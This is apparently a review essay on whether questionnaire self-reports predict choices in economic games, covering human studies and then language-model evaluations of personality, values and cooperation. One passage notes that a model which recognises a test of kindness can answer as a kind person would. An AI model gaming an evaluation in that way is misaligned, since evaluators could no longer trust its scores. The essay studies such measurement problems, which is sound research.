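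Kagel and McGee (2014) found that agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*. Schroeder, Nettle and McElreath (2015), in *Interactions between personality and institutions in cooperative behaviour in humans*, describe laboratory results on personality and cooperation as inconsistent. They suggest that this may be partly because psychologists, unlike economists, often use imaginary partners and money. Chance probably contributes too. Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between agreeableness and cooperation in social dilemmas at 0.07 across 47 samples, which is too small for one experiment of ordinary size to detect reliably.

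For social value orientation, real money seems to have the opposite effect. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) combined 82 studies of social dilemmas and found an average correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that didn't pay participants and 0.23 in studies that did. This fits the principle of matching the question to the act, since a hypothetical allocation is more like a hypothetical game than a paid one.

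*Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026) compared hypothetical and paid choices by the same people. The researchers gave 259 students at the University of Verona an online survey that included a prisoner's dilemma described as a story. At least a week later, the students played a prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, with different payoffs and up to €19 at stake. Both times, they said how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. The researchers classed those who would copy the other player's move as conditional cooperators and those who would always defect as free riders.

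Overall, 72% of the students stayed in the same class, but about 66% would have matched by chance because most students were conditional cooperators on both occasions. Among students who were conditional cooperators in the survey, 82% were also conditional cooperators when playing for real money, compared with 58% of the other students (a correlation of 0.22). The survey was worst at identifying free riders. Of the 48 in the laboratory, 40 had said in the survey that they would return cooperation.

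Even so, the hypothetical game was the best predictor in the survey. None of the Big Five traits significantly predicted who would cooperate conditionally, and neither did the composite scores for trust, altruism and reciprocity or a 30-item scale of cooperative skills. Patience did, but contrary to expectation, patient students cooperated less. Together, the 19 predictors explained only about 2% of the variation after adjustment for their number.

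### Questions about trust and generosity

Surveys have asked people for decades whether most people can be trusted. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson, Scheinkman and Soutter asked fewer than 200 Harvard undergraduates this and similar questions, then had them play a trust game. The answers predicted how much a receiver would return but not how much a sender would risk, so the questions seemed to measure trustworthiness rather than trust. Senders' reports of past trusting behavior, such as lending possessions to friends, predicted their choices better.

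One possible explanation is that people judge others by themselves, so someone who would return the money assumes that others would too. Trust scales do better in the pooled evidence from Thielmann and colleagues, where they correlate with sending at 0.16 across 44 samples. But their correlations with returning money (0.11) and with giving in the dictator game (0.13) are nearly as high, which suggests that trust scales partly measure general goodwill.

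To find better survey questions, Falk and colleagues had 409 students at the University of Bonn answer a large number of them and play paid games in sessions a week apart. They then kept the questions that best predicted the students' choices. Economists call this procedure experimental validation. The resulting module covers risk, patience, altruism, trust, reciprocity and the punishment of unfairness, and a version of it became the Global Preference Survey. Fallucchi and colleagues report that correlations between the final survey scores and the matching paid choices ranged from 0.26 for trust to 0.59 for patience, with a correlation of 0.44 for returning kindness.

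In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) dispute that these questions can stand in for choices. They examined the module's 0-to-10 self-ratings in about 13,000 responses from eight datasets, including representative samples of Americans. Even after correcting for random error, they found that correlations with paid choices were, on average, about two-thirds as large as those in the Bonn data. The table shows three of the self-ratings among 1,950 Americans, with the game that each is meant to predict in bold.

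| Self-rating | Given in dictator game | Sent in trust game | Returned in trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism: willing to share without expecting anything back | **0.32** | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Trust: assumes that people have good intentions | 0.21 | **0.17** | 0.08 |
| Reciprocity: willing to return a stranger's favour | 0.30 | 0.29 | **0.24** |

The altruism question predicts giving best, as it should, but a correlation of 0.32 leaves about 90% of the variation in giving unexplained. The trust question predicts giving (0.21) slightly better than trusting (0.17). The standard errors are nearly 0.04, so this gap could be chance, but the question clearly does not predict trusting specifically. Someone who rates herself highly on reciprocity is likely to be somewhat more generous in every role, so her answer is a poor measure of reciprocity in particular.

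Chapman and colleagues also found that self-ratings vary between groups for reasons unrelated to play. Older Americans rate themselves as more altruistic than younger ones do, and women rate themselves higher than men do. These differences barely change after controlling for how much each person gave in the dictator game, although they should shrink if they reflected altruism as the game measures it. The researchers also ranked American states by self-rated altruism and by giving, and found no significant relation between the two rankings. Part of the reason may be how people use the rating scale. Those who scored low on a short reasoning test were much more likely to answer 0, 5 or 10.

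The two sides tested partly different things. The module combines self-ratings with hypothetical choices, but Chapman and colleagues tested only the self-ratings. They are hopeful that hypothetical choices can substitute for paid ones, which fits the results from Verona. The games also differed, since dictators in Bonn gave to a charity and those in the newer studies gave to another participant. The altruism question mentions giving to charity, so it matched the Bonn game better.

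However, Chapman and colleagues have the stronger case on self-ratings. When a researcher picks the best of many questions in one sample, some will have done well partly by luck, and their correlations will usually fall in the next sample. Fallucchi and colleagues calculated an average correlation of only 0.21 across all the candidate questions in the Bonn study. That is close to what Thielmann and colleagues found for the better personality scales, and is probably a fairer guide to how well a new self-report question will predict choices.

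### Closeness to the partner

In the experiment by Glaeser and colleagues, some pairs of students already knew each other, and the closer their social ties, the more the senders sent and the receivers returned. Leider, Möbius, Rosenblat and Do (2009) separated the reasons people give more to friends in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*. They had people divide money with friends and with strangers from their own social network, and varied whether the recipient would find out who had made the choice. People gave friends 52% more than strangers even when the friend would never know. They gave another 24% more when the friend would find out and the gift increased the total to be shared, presumably because the friend could repay them later.

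These researchers measured closeness mainly by who knew whom. In *Measuring Group Cohesion to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships in Team Production*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano asked group members how close they felt to one another, using a measure that includes the overlapping circles of the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale. The members then played a weakest-link game, in which each chooses a level of effort and the lowest choice limits what everyone earns. High effort is worthwhile only if everyone makes it, much as hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner hunts stag too.

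Groups whose members felt close were very likely to settle on high effort, which earned everyone more, and a preregistered replication found the same relation. Closeness seemed to encourage high effort mainly by making members more confident that the others would choose it, and much less by increasing their concern for the others' earnings.

This is the best evidence that a self-report of connection predicts play. The design helped, because the question was about the same people who would play the game and the game rewarded confidence in them. The result is weak evidence about games in which a player gains by letting the partner down. Closeness may still matter in those games, as the gifts to friends suggest, but through care for the partner or hope of repayment. The groups also differed in more than their reported closeness, since people who feel close usually know one another and may have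 been predicting their friends' choices from experience.

### Connection to people in general

Researchers have paid much less attention to general feelings of connection. Thielmann and colleagues found 51 traits that recur in studies of games, but loneliness and a sense of belonging are not among them. The nearest is affiliation, the desire for warm and friendly relations. Its average correlation with prosocial play was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.11) in 14 samples with 3,251 people, so the relation is probably real but of little use for prediction. Affiliation, like the need to belong, is also a desire for connection rather than a feeling of being connected.

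Some evidence links loneliness to distrust. In *Loneliness and the Social Brain* (2021), Lieberz and colleagues screened 3,678 adults and compared 42 who scored high on loneliness with 40 who scored low. The lonely group reported less trust in others and preferred more physical distance from a stranger. Their brain activity also differed when they decided whether to trust someone. But self-reported trust only weakly predicts how much money people send in a trust game. Comparing two extreme groups also makes a relation look stronger than it would in the whole population.

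Experiments on exclusion can test whether losing a sense of connection changes behaviour. In *Social Exclusion Decreases Prosocial Behavior* (2007), Twenge, Baumeister and colleagues reported seven experiments in which they falsely told some participants that a personality test predicted a lonely future, or that the other participants had rejected them. These participants then gave less to a student fund, volunteered less, and helped less after a staged accident. They also cooperated less with another student in a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Reduced empathy appeared to explain the effect.

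Other experiments found that exclusion can have the opposite effect. *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* (Maner, DeWall and colleagues, 2007) found that excluded people were more eager to make friends and gave larger rewards to new partners. They did not do this for the people who had excluded them, or for new partners they didn't expect to meet face to face. This may reconcile the two sets of results. Excluded people have a reason to be generous when they hope to make a friend, but most economic games pair people with a stranger they will never meet.

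The exclusion experiments also don't show that a loneliness score would predict play. They test the effect of a recent rejection, while a loneliness questionnaire measures differences in how lonely people have felt for years. A rejection may make someone less cooperative for an hour even if chronically lonely people play like everyone else.

### From the game to everyday conduct

Chapman and colleagues judge self-ratings against paid choices, as is customary in economics. This assumes that the games capture something that matters outside the laboratory. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) call the question of whether they do "largely unresolved". They examined 52 papers in the top five economics journals that used dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games and contained no field data. Of these, 34 connected the games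 to real settings, most often social and household life, politics, pay schemes and charity. Researchers seldom agree in advance on which behaviour a game should predict, so they can dismiss a failure by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, or find an analogy to explain a success afterwards.

Several studies found sensible relations between play in economic games and behaviour outside them. Karlan (2005) had borrowers in a Peruvian microcredit programme play a trust game. Receivers who returned more were more likely to repay their loans over the following year. Senders who sent more were worse at repaying and saved less, which suggests that sending measured a taste for gambling as much as trust. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game used shrimp traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape. In Ethiopia,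 Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) found that groups with more conditional cooperators managed their shared forests better.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) ran a more systematic test, in which the same people played several games, faced several requests for help or donations outside the games, and reported their past behaviour. The games poorly explained both how people responded to the requests and what they reported about their past. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether the games predicted helpfulness broadly, whereas the successful studies had looked at behaviour that closely resembled the game, such as repaying a lender or conserving a shared stock of shrimp.

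Part of the problem may be the reliance on single acts, as it was in older research on attitudes. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and record their helpful acts every day for two weeks. A single game predicted a single act poorly, but the relation became much stronger as the researchers averaged over more rounds and more acts. But because participants reported their own helpful acts, people who like to appear generous may have strengthened the relation by both giving more in the games and recording more helpful acts in the diary.

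## How the gap is measured in language models

A person who answers the same question a hundred times remembers the earlier answers and gets bored, but a language model can answer it in a hundred separate conversations with no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore easily average away much of the random error that weakens studies of people. Deciding what counts as a respondent is harder, because a hundred conversations with one model might be a hundred observations or one observation measured very precisely.

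### Building a test

To test whether self-reported trustworthiness predicts what a model does in the trust game, a researcher first has to decide which choice the trait should affect, in this case how much the receiver returns.

The researcher next adapts the questionnaire, because a statement such as "I repay money that I borrow from friends" assumes experiences that a model hasn't had. Contreras (2026) avoided this problem in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things that models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests. The items begin with phrases like "I tend to" rather than "I feel". New items fit models better, but there are no human scores to compare the results with.

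Contreras put each self-report item to each model 30 times, always in a new conversation at a temperature of 1, and used the average as the model's score. Repeating identical wording shows how much the answers vary from random sampling, but not whether they depend on the phrasing. Testing that also requires paraphrasing both the items and the game instructions.

The game takes place in a new conversation. If it has several rounds, Wang and colleagues recommend asking for one decision at a time and keeping the earlier rounds visible to the model. When they put all 25 of their point-sharing decisions in one prompt, the consistency index fell from 0.97 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.99 to 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B, but barely changed for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues also suggest asking the model questions to check that it understands the rules, and reporting how many of its answers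 were unusable.

Open-ended behaviour is harder to score than a game, where the fraction of the money returned is already a number. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing, and their ratings were so noisy that even a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Using other language models as raters is cheaper but can mislead. On a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models and at 0.18 with ratings by people.

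### What counts as a respondent

The last step is to relate the two sets of scores, and researchers have done this with three kinds of respondent.

In a comparison across models, each model contributes one self-report score and one behaviour score. This suits someone choosing between models who wants to know whether the one that describes itself as more trustworthy will return more money. Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so the 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated respondents would. Contreras therefore repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time.

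The gap can be measured within one model by varying its settings. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the temperature, the system prompt and the random seed (a number that fixes the random draws), which gave 54 conditions per model. They then calculated the correlation between self-reports and behaviour separately for each model. This shows whether a change that raises a model's self-report also changes its behaviour.

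In a comparison across personas, the model plays different characters. Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 character descriptions and 60 conditions per model. A high correlation between self-reported traits and choices would show that the model plays each character consistently, which matters to a company that gives its assistant a personality. The model's description of itself without a persona could still be inaccurate.

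Self-reports and choices can be related in one of these comparisons but not in another. In this invented example, three models each rate their own generosity from 1 to 7 and play a dictator game with $10, under four settings. Each cell shows the self-rating, then the gift.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, $1 | 2, $3 | 4, $1 | 4, $3 | 3, $2 |
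| Model B | 3, $3 | 3, $5 | 5, $3 | 5, $5 | 4, $4 |
| Model C | 4, $5 | 4, $7 | 6, $5 | 6, $7 | 5, $6 |

The correlation between self-ratings and gifts is 1 across the models' averages but 0 within each model. When Model A's self-rating rises from 2 to 4, for example, its average gift stays at $2. A buyer could therefore use the questionnaire to choose the most generous model, but an engineer who rewrote the system prompt until Model A rated itself higher would not make it give more. Pooling all twelve cells gives a correlation of 0.54, which describes neither the relationship across models nor the one within them.

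The settings also limit what a researcher can find. If two conditions differ only in the random seed, the model is the same in both, and there is no reason to expect a high self-rating in one conversation to go with a generous choice in another. Only a change in temperature or system prompt could produce such a link. A correlation near zero across settings may mean that the settings were too similar, so the researcher should check whether they changed the model's behaviour.

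### Correlations and their uncertainty

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the points lie to a straight line. The Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. If four models rate themselves 3, 4, 5 and 6 and give $1, $2, $3 and $10, the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.89 because the last gift is far above the line through the first three. Spearman is safer when one extreme model could dominate the result or when the steps on a rating scale may not be equal.

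*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used Spearman correlations across models to study tests of sexism, racism and moral views. It found that the tests related to one another much as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism scores, but that test scores had negative or weakly positive correlations with the models' behaviour in related tasks. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that either predicts behaviour.

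With few models, a correlation is also very uncertain. Suppose that a study of 24 models finds a correlation of 0.30. The standard way to calculate a 95% interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ ln((1 + 0.30)/(1 − 0.30)) ≈ 0.310

The standard error on this scale depends only on the number of models:

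1/√(24 − 3) ≈ 0.218

The interval for z is 0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.218, or about −0.118 to 0.737. Converting the ends back to correlations gives −0.12 to 0.63. The result is compatible with both no relation and one about three times as strong as that found with the best trait scales in people.

Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. By the same formula, confirming a correlation of 0.20 would take nearly 200, and it would be hard to find that many models that are not closely related.

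Studies that calculate a correlation for each model and task often pool these correlations, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled interval can be narrow, but it describes the models in the study better than it describes models in general. Kocielnik and colleagues also recalculated their results on random resamples of the 11 models. For one effect of personas, the pooled interval ran from 0.00 to 0.32, and the interval from resampling ran from −0.05 to 0.35.

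Another summary is the share of effects with the expected sign. If self-reports were useless, about half of the correlations would still have the right sign by luck. Kocielnik and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only correlations that were also significant at the 5% level, which would happen by chance 2.5% of the time. Of their 77 correlations, 41 passed, compared with about two expected by chance. But the count depends on which sign the researchers expected. In a test of unconscious bias, they expected models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes to show more of them, as sometimes happens in people, so negative correlations counted as successes even though taking those self-reports at face value would have led to wrong predictions.

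### Differences between self-rated and observed scores

A researcher can also subtract one score from the other. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) scored questionnaire answers and behaviour in written scenarios on the same percentage scale and found an average gap of 22.7 points. In a fifth of the comparisons, the gap was at least 40 points. The average gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios.

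A gap of this kind measures something different from a correlation. If every model overrates its generosity by 30 points, the gap is large, but the self-ratings still show which model is the most generous. The average gap across models can also be zero when the self-ratings put the models in the wrong order, which makes the questionnaire useless for choosing between them.

Behaviour also varies from task to task, so the gap depends on which task the researcher picks. *Your LLM, Your Style* compared four types of task, including making first-person decisions, giving advice and carrying out jobs. A model's highest and lowest behaviour scores for the same trait were 23.4 points apart on average, about the same as the gap between self-report and behaviour.

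The subtraction is harder to justify in economic games because a rating and a sum of money have no common scale. Nobody can say whether a self-rating of 6 out of 7 for generosity corresponds to giving $5 or $8. A correlation avoids this problem because it doesn't require converting ratings into dollars.

### When every model gives the same answer

Developers train models to be helpful and considerate, and many models describe themselves that way. If 20 out of 24 models rate their kindness between 6.8 and 7.0, their ranking depends mostly on small, chance differences in wording and sampling, so it can't predict much. If all 24 answer exactly 7, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the ratings, which is zero.

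A smaller spread weakens a correlation well before that point. Suppose that self-ratings would correlate at r with behaviour in a varied group, and that the actual group has only a fraction u of that spread. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter around it everywhere, the correlation becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.50, halving the spread reduces it to 0.28, and cutting the spread to a fifth reduces it to 0.11.

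Halving is realistic, at least for simulated respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in place of people. For the median model, the answers to an item varied 0.55 times as much as people's on one questionnaire and 0.47 times as much on another. The answers also agreed with one another more closely than people's did, so most of the scales appeared more reliable than they are in people, and a researcher who checked only this kind of reliability would overrate the data.

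Choices in games can also vary too little for self-reports to predict them. When Wang and colleagues ran a dictator game 100 times with GPT-4o, it gave away exactly $50 of its $100 every time, so there were no differences between runs for a self-report to predict. Averaged over five decisions, a measure of spread was 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.23 for people.

Researchers can look for more variation by asking questions that force a trade-off, using several exchange rates between the player's money and the partner's, or comparing personas. Before calculating correlations, they should report the average and spread of both measures. If all the models rate themselves as very generous and some keep all the money, that is worth knowing even when the correlation is close to zero.

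### Comparing general principles with choices in context

Gu and colleagues compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general with how often it followed that principle in particular cases, rather than correlating scores. They wrote 23 general questions, each with two possible answers, and paraphrased each one ten times. A model that endorsed a principle in 9 of the 11 versions of a question had a stated probability of 9/11, or 0.82.

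They then wrote 124 scenarios, 15 to 39 for each of five areas, in which each option stood for one of the two principles. From one scenario to the next, they changed a single feature, such as the number of people at risk, the gender of the person choosing, or whether most other players had taken a gamble. If the model follows the principle in 5 of 10 scenarios, the absolute deviation is 0.82 − 0.50, or 0.32.

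Their second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole distributions of answers. If p is the stated probability of each option and q is the revealed one, the divergence is the sum over both options of

q × log₁₀(q/p)

In the example, the gap is about 0.11. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows very large when a model often chooses something in context that it almost never endorsed in general. The table gives the averages for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models left after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was excluded.

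| Area | Absolute deviation, GPT-4.1 | Absolute deviation, Gemini | Divergence, GPT-4.1 | Divergence, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| Other | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| All 23 principles | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

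In reciprocity, the area closest to the trust game, GPT-4.1's choices were especially far from its stated principles. Overall, the two models had almost the same absolute deviation, but GPT-4.1 had the higher divergence. Gu and colleagues interpret this to mean that context changes GPT-4.1's "internal reasoning" more deeply. Both measures come from the same counts of answers, so they can't support that interpretation.

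The divergence also depends on an arbitrary constant. When a model never endorsed an option when asked in general terms, the formula would have divided by zero, so the researchers added 0.001 to the stated probability. This produced the highest value in the study, 3.0, for GPT-4.1 on a question about reciprocity. Adding 0.01 would have produced 2.0. That question and one about risk account for a third of GPT-4.1's average.

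Some of the absolute deviation is probably due to chance, because there were only about five scenarios per principle. With so few answers, a model that favoured a principle with probability 0.8 both in general and in context would still show an average deviation of about 0.17, nearly half of what the study found.

The scenarios don't always test the stated principle either. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone could hold both views without contradiction. In a blog post about the study, Nottingham, who researches stated and revealed preferences in models, objects to scenarios that give the model a human identity. She also objects to treating it as gender bias when a model forced to choose between "he" and "she" for a nurse or an engineer picks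 one.

The study shows that small changes of context can reverse a model's choice, and that the model's explanation may leave out the cause. GPT-4.1 chose a richer partner for Kate and a more attractive one for Peter when only the genders had changed, yet it justified the choice for Kate by compatibility. Because the study tested only two models, it can't show whether models with a stronger stated principle are more likely to act on it.

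### Letting the model decline to choose

Gu and colleagues discarded neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models can give such answers. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, taken from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave.

For the stated ranking, each model compared every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. The values that won the most comparisons ranked highest. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, it monitors a clinical trial and must decide whether to report a lie. Another language model had labelled the values behind each action, and people had checked the labels. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the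 chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. The researchers turned these results into a ranking with the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings for each model.

In the forced version, the model had to pick one of two options. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The right-hand column shows how the models' correlations related to their general capability, for the 16 models scored on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

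| Question about values | Choice in dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

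Llama-3.1-405B's stated values appear to predict its choices poorly under the first protocol and well under the second. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing weak preferences. A model with no real preference between privacy and creativity must still pick one in the forced version, and these near-random picks add noise to the ranking.

The correlations under the third protocol are low for the simpler reason that many models answered "equal" or "it depends" to most of the dilemmas. The researchers built the rankings only from the remaining, decisive answers. The stated rankings have the same weakness, because models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A model that is neutral 98% of the time leaves 24 decisive answers from which to rank 16 values, so a correlation near zero may only reflect a lack of data.

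The method has two other limitations. If the 16 values are treated as a sample, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to 0.63, and one of 0.7 has an interval of about 0.31 to 0.89. These intervals overlap, so the rise across many models is better evidence than the figures for any one model. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes the rankings easy to reproduce but hides how close each choice was. A model that gives privacy a 51% probability chooses it every time, as does a model that gives it 99%.

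Finally, Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into the system prompt for the dilemmas, with an instruction always to follow the higher value. A few small models, such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly. Many others got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. Even a model that followed the instruction faithfully would have scored badly if it saw different values at stake from those in the labels. The length of the list may also matter, since Liu and colleagues had earlier found that such prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values and 4% with six.

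The second of the three protocols is the closest to a test that compares questionnaire answers with play in an economic game, because the game requires the model to make a move. Researchers running such a test could let the model answer "it depends" on the questionnaire and report how often it does.

### Order effects and agreement bias

Models' answers can depend on the wording of a question, the order of its options and the earlier items in the conversation. Gupta and colleagues, cited by Contreras, found that the same model returned almost opposite personality profiles when the wording changed. Salecha and colleagues, whom he also cites, found that answers moved towards the flattering end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model answered more items in one conversation. Asking each item in a fresh conversation prevents this shift. Presenting the options in every order and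 averaging the results, as Mahajan and colleagues did with their pairs of values, cancels much of the effect of order.

A harder problem is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire in which about half of the items are reversed, so that someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Among nearly 21,000 people, average answers to the two kinds of item had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, which means that models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with its opposite.

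With balanced items, a researcher can separate the trait from the bias. If F is the average answer to the forward items, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that averages 4.5 on the forward items and 4.1 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, has a trait score of 3.2, close to the middle, and a bias of 1.3. On a questionnaire with only forward items, it would have scored 4.5 and looked extremely anxious. Using this method, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Bias was lower in proprietary models than in open ones, but still present.

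Most items on the Social Connectedness Scale describe feeling distant from others, so a model that agrees with every statement would appear isolated on it, but well connected on a scale made of statements about closeness. Using equal numbers of both kinds of statement corrects for this, although for many models little variation in the trait may remain.

Choices in games are open to the same bias. A model that tends to pick whatever is labelled "A" will look cooperative if cooperation is always option A. Researchers should swap the labels in half of the runs. For sums of money, they can let the model type an amount instead of picking from a list, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

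### Familiar scales, familiar games and imaginary money

Published questionnaires and their scoring rules are widely available online. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the content and scoring of four popular questionnaires. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait an item measures. When a key word was hidden from each item, GPT-5 filled in the correct word 79% of the time, and the average model did so 39% of the time. When asked to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

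Memory does not explain all of this, since anyone who reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can guess that it is about extraversion. When the models tried to recall whole items, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait would be. A model that can hit a target score when asked also may not aim for one otherwise. But a model that recognises a test of kindness can easily answer as a kind person would, so a high score is weak evidence of kindness. New or reworded items reduce the reliance on memory, though their purpose may still be obvious.

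The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game are at least as well known as any questionnaire. A researcher can change the story and the payoffs while keeping the structure, and check whether the model's choices stay the same. If a model cooperates only when it recognises the textbook version, researchers should not expect its self-report to predict its choices elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues suggest describing to a model the same payment rules used in experiments with people, so that the results are comparable. When they removed these imaginary payments, the models' choices were about as consistent as before, although larger imaginary stakes made Qwen2.5-7B less consistent. That comparison covered only consistency, and a model could be equally consistent while giving away much more or much less. Testing whether imaginary stakes affect generosity would require varying them and comparing the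 amounts given.

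## How consistent models' choices are from game to game

A questionnaire score can predict a model's choices only if those choices follow some pattern. If a model cooperates in one version of the prisoner's dilemma and defects in the next for no identifiable reason, no score will predict both choices. Thielmann and colleagues report that people's choices in different games correlate at about 0.40. Models' choices are more consistent than this in some comparisons and much less consistent in others.

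### Differences between models and developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. The prompt gave the rules in words, showed all earlier rounds and labelled the options with arbitrary letters. Most games lasted ten rounds.

The models behaved alike in some games. Their coordination rates in games such as the stag hunt ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their competitiveness scores in auctions and similar games ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which is how many steps ahead a player reasons. The models differed so little on these measures that there was little variation for their self-reports to predict.

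Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a large gap of 70 percentage points. Affonso calls this a 48-fold spread, but the ratio is so high partly because the lowest rate is close to zero. Defection rates ranged from 28.5% to 98.5%, a spread of about 3.5-fold. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

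| Developer | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended thinking: 39–40%; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6: 69–72% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 39%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15%; GPT-5 Mini: 6%; GPT-5 Nano: 2%; GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8%; 2.5 Flash: 29%; 3 Flash: 57%; 3 Pro: 56% |

Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The table suggests that the developer predicts cooperation well mainly for Anthropic's larger models. OpenAI's and Google's models are spread over most of the range of cooperation, which has fallen over time among OpenAI's small models and risen among Google's. A questionnaire given to GPT-4o Mini would therefore poorly predict how GPT-5 Mini plays, so researchers have to test each version separately.

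The models also faced different opponents, which may explain some of the gap between them. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another and simple programmed strategies, while the nine larger models played only the programmed strategies, once per condition. Some models respond strongly to what their partner does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds with a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, but in only 49% with a partner that cooperates half the time. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate about 2% of the time with either.

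An average also doesn't show when in a game a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until the ninth, then defected in the tenth and last round of every game, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Asking models whether they cooperate "in general" would not reveal this difference, but asking about the last round might.

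### Whether cooperation carries over to other games

In Affonso's data, models that cooperated more also tended to show more trust. On an index based on trust games, GPT-5 Nano had the lowest score (0.03) and Claude Opus 4.5 the highest (0.66).

Models' cooperation rates didn't seem to predict how they bargained. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the sum. When models played one another, their average demands were between 32% and 51%, whatever their cooperation rates. Affonso concludes that a model that cooperates 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't demand less in bargaining, and calls the two dispositions "orthogonal".

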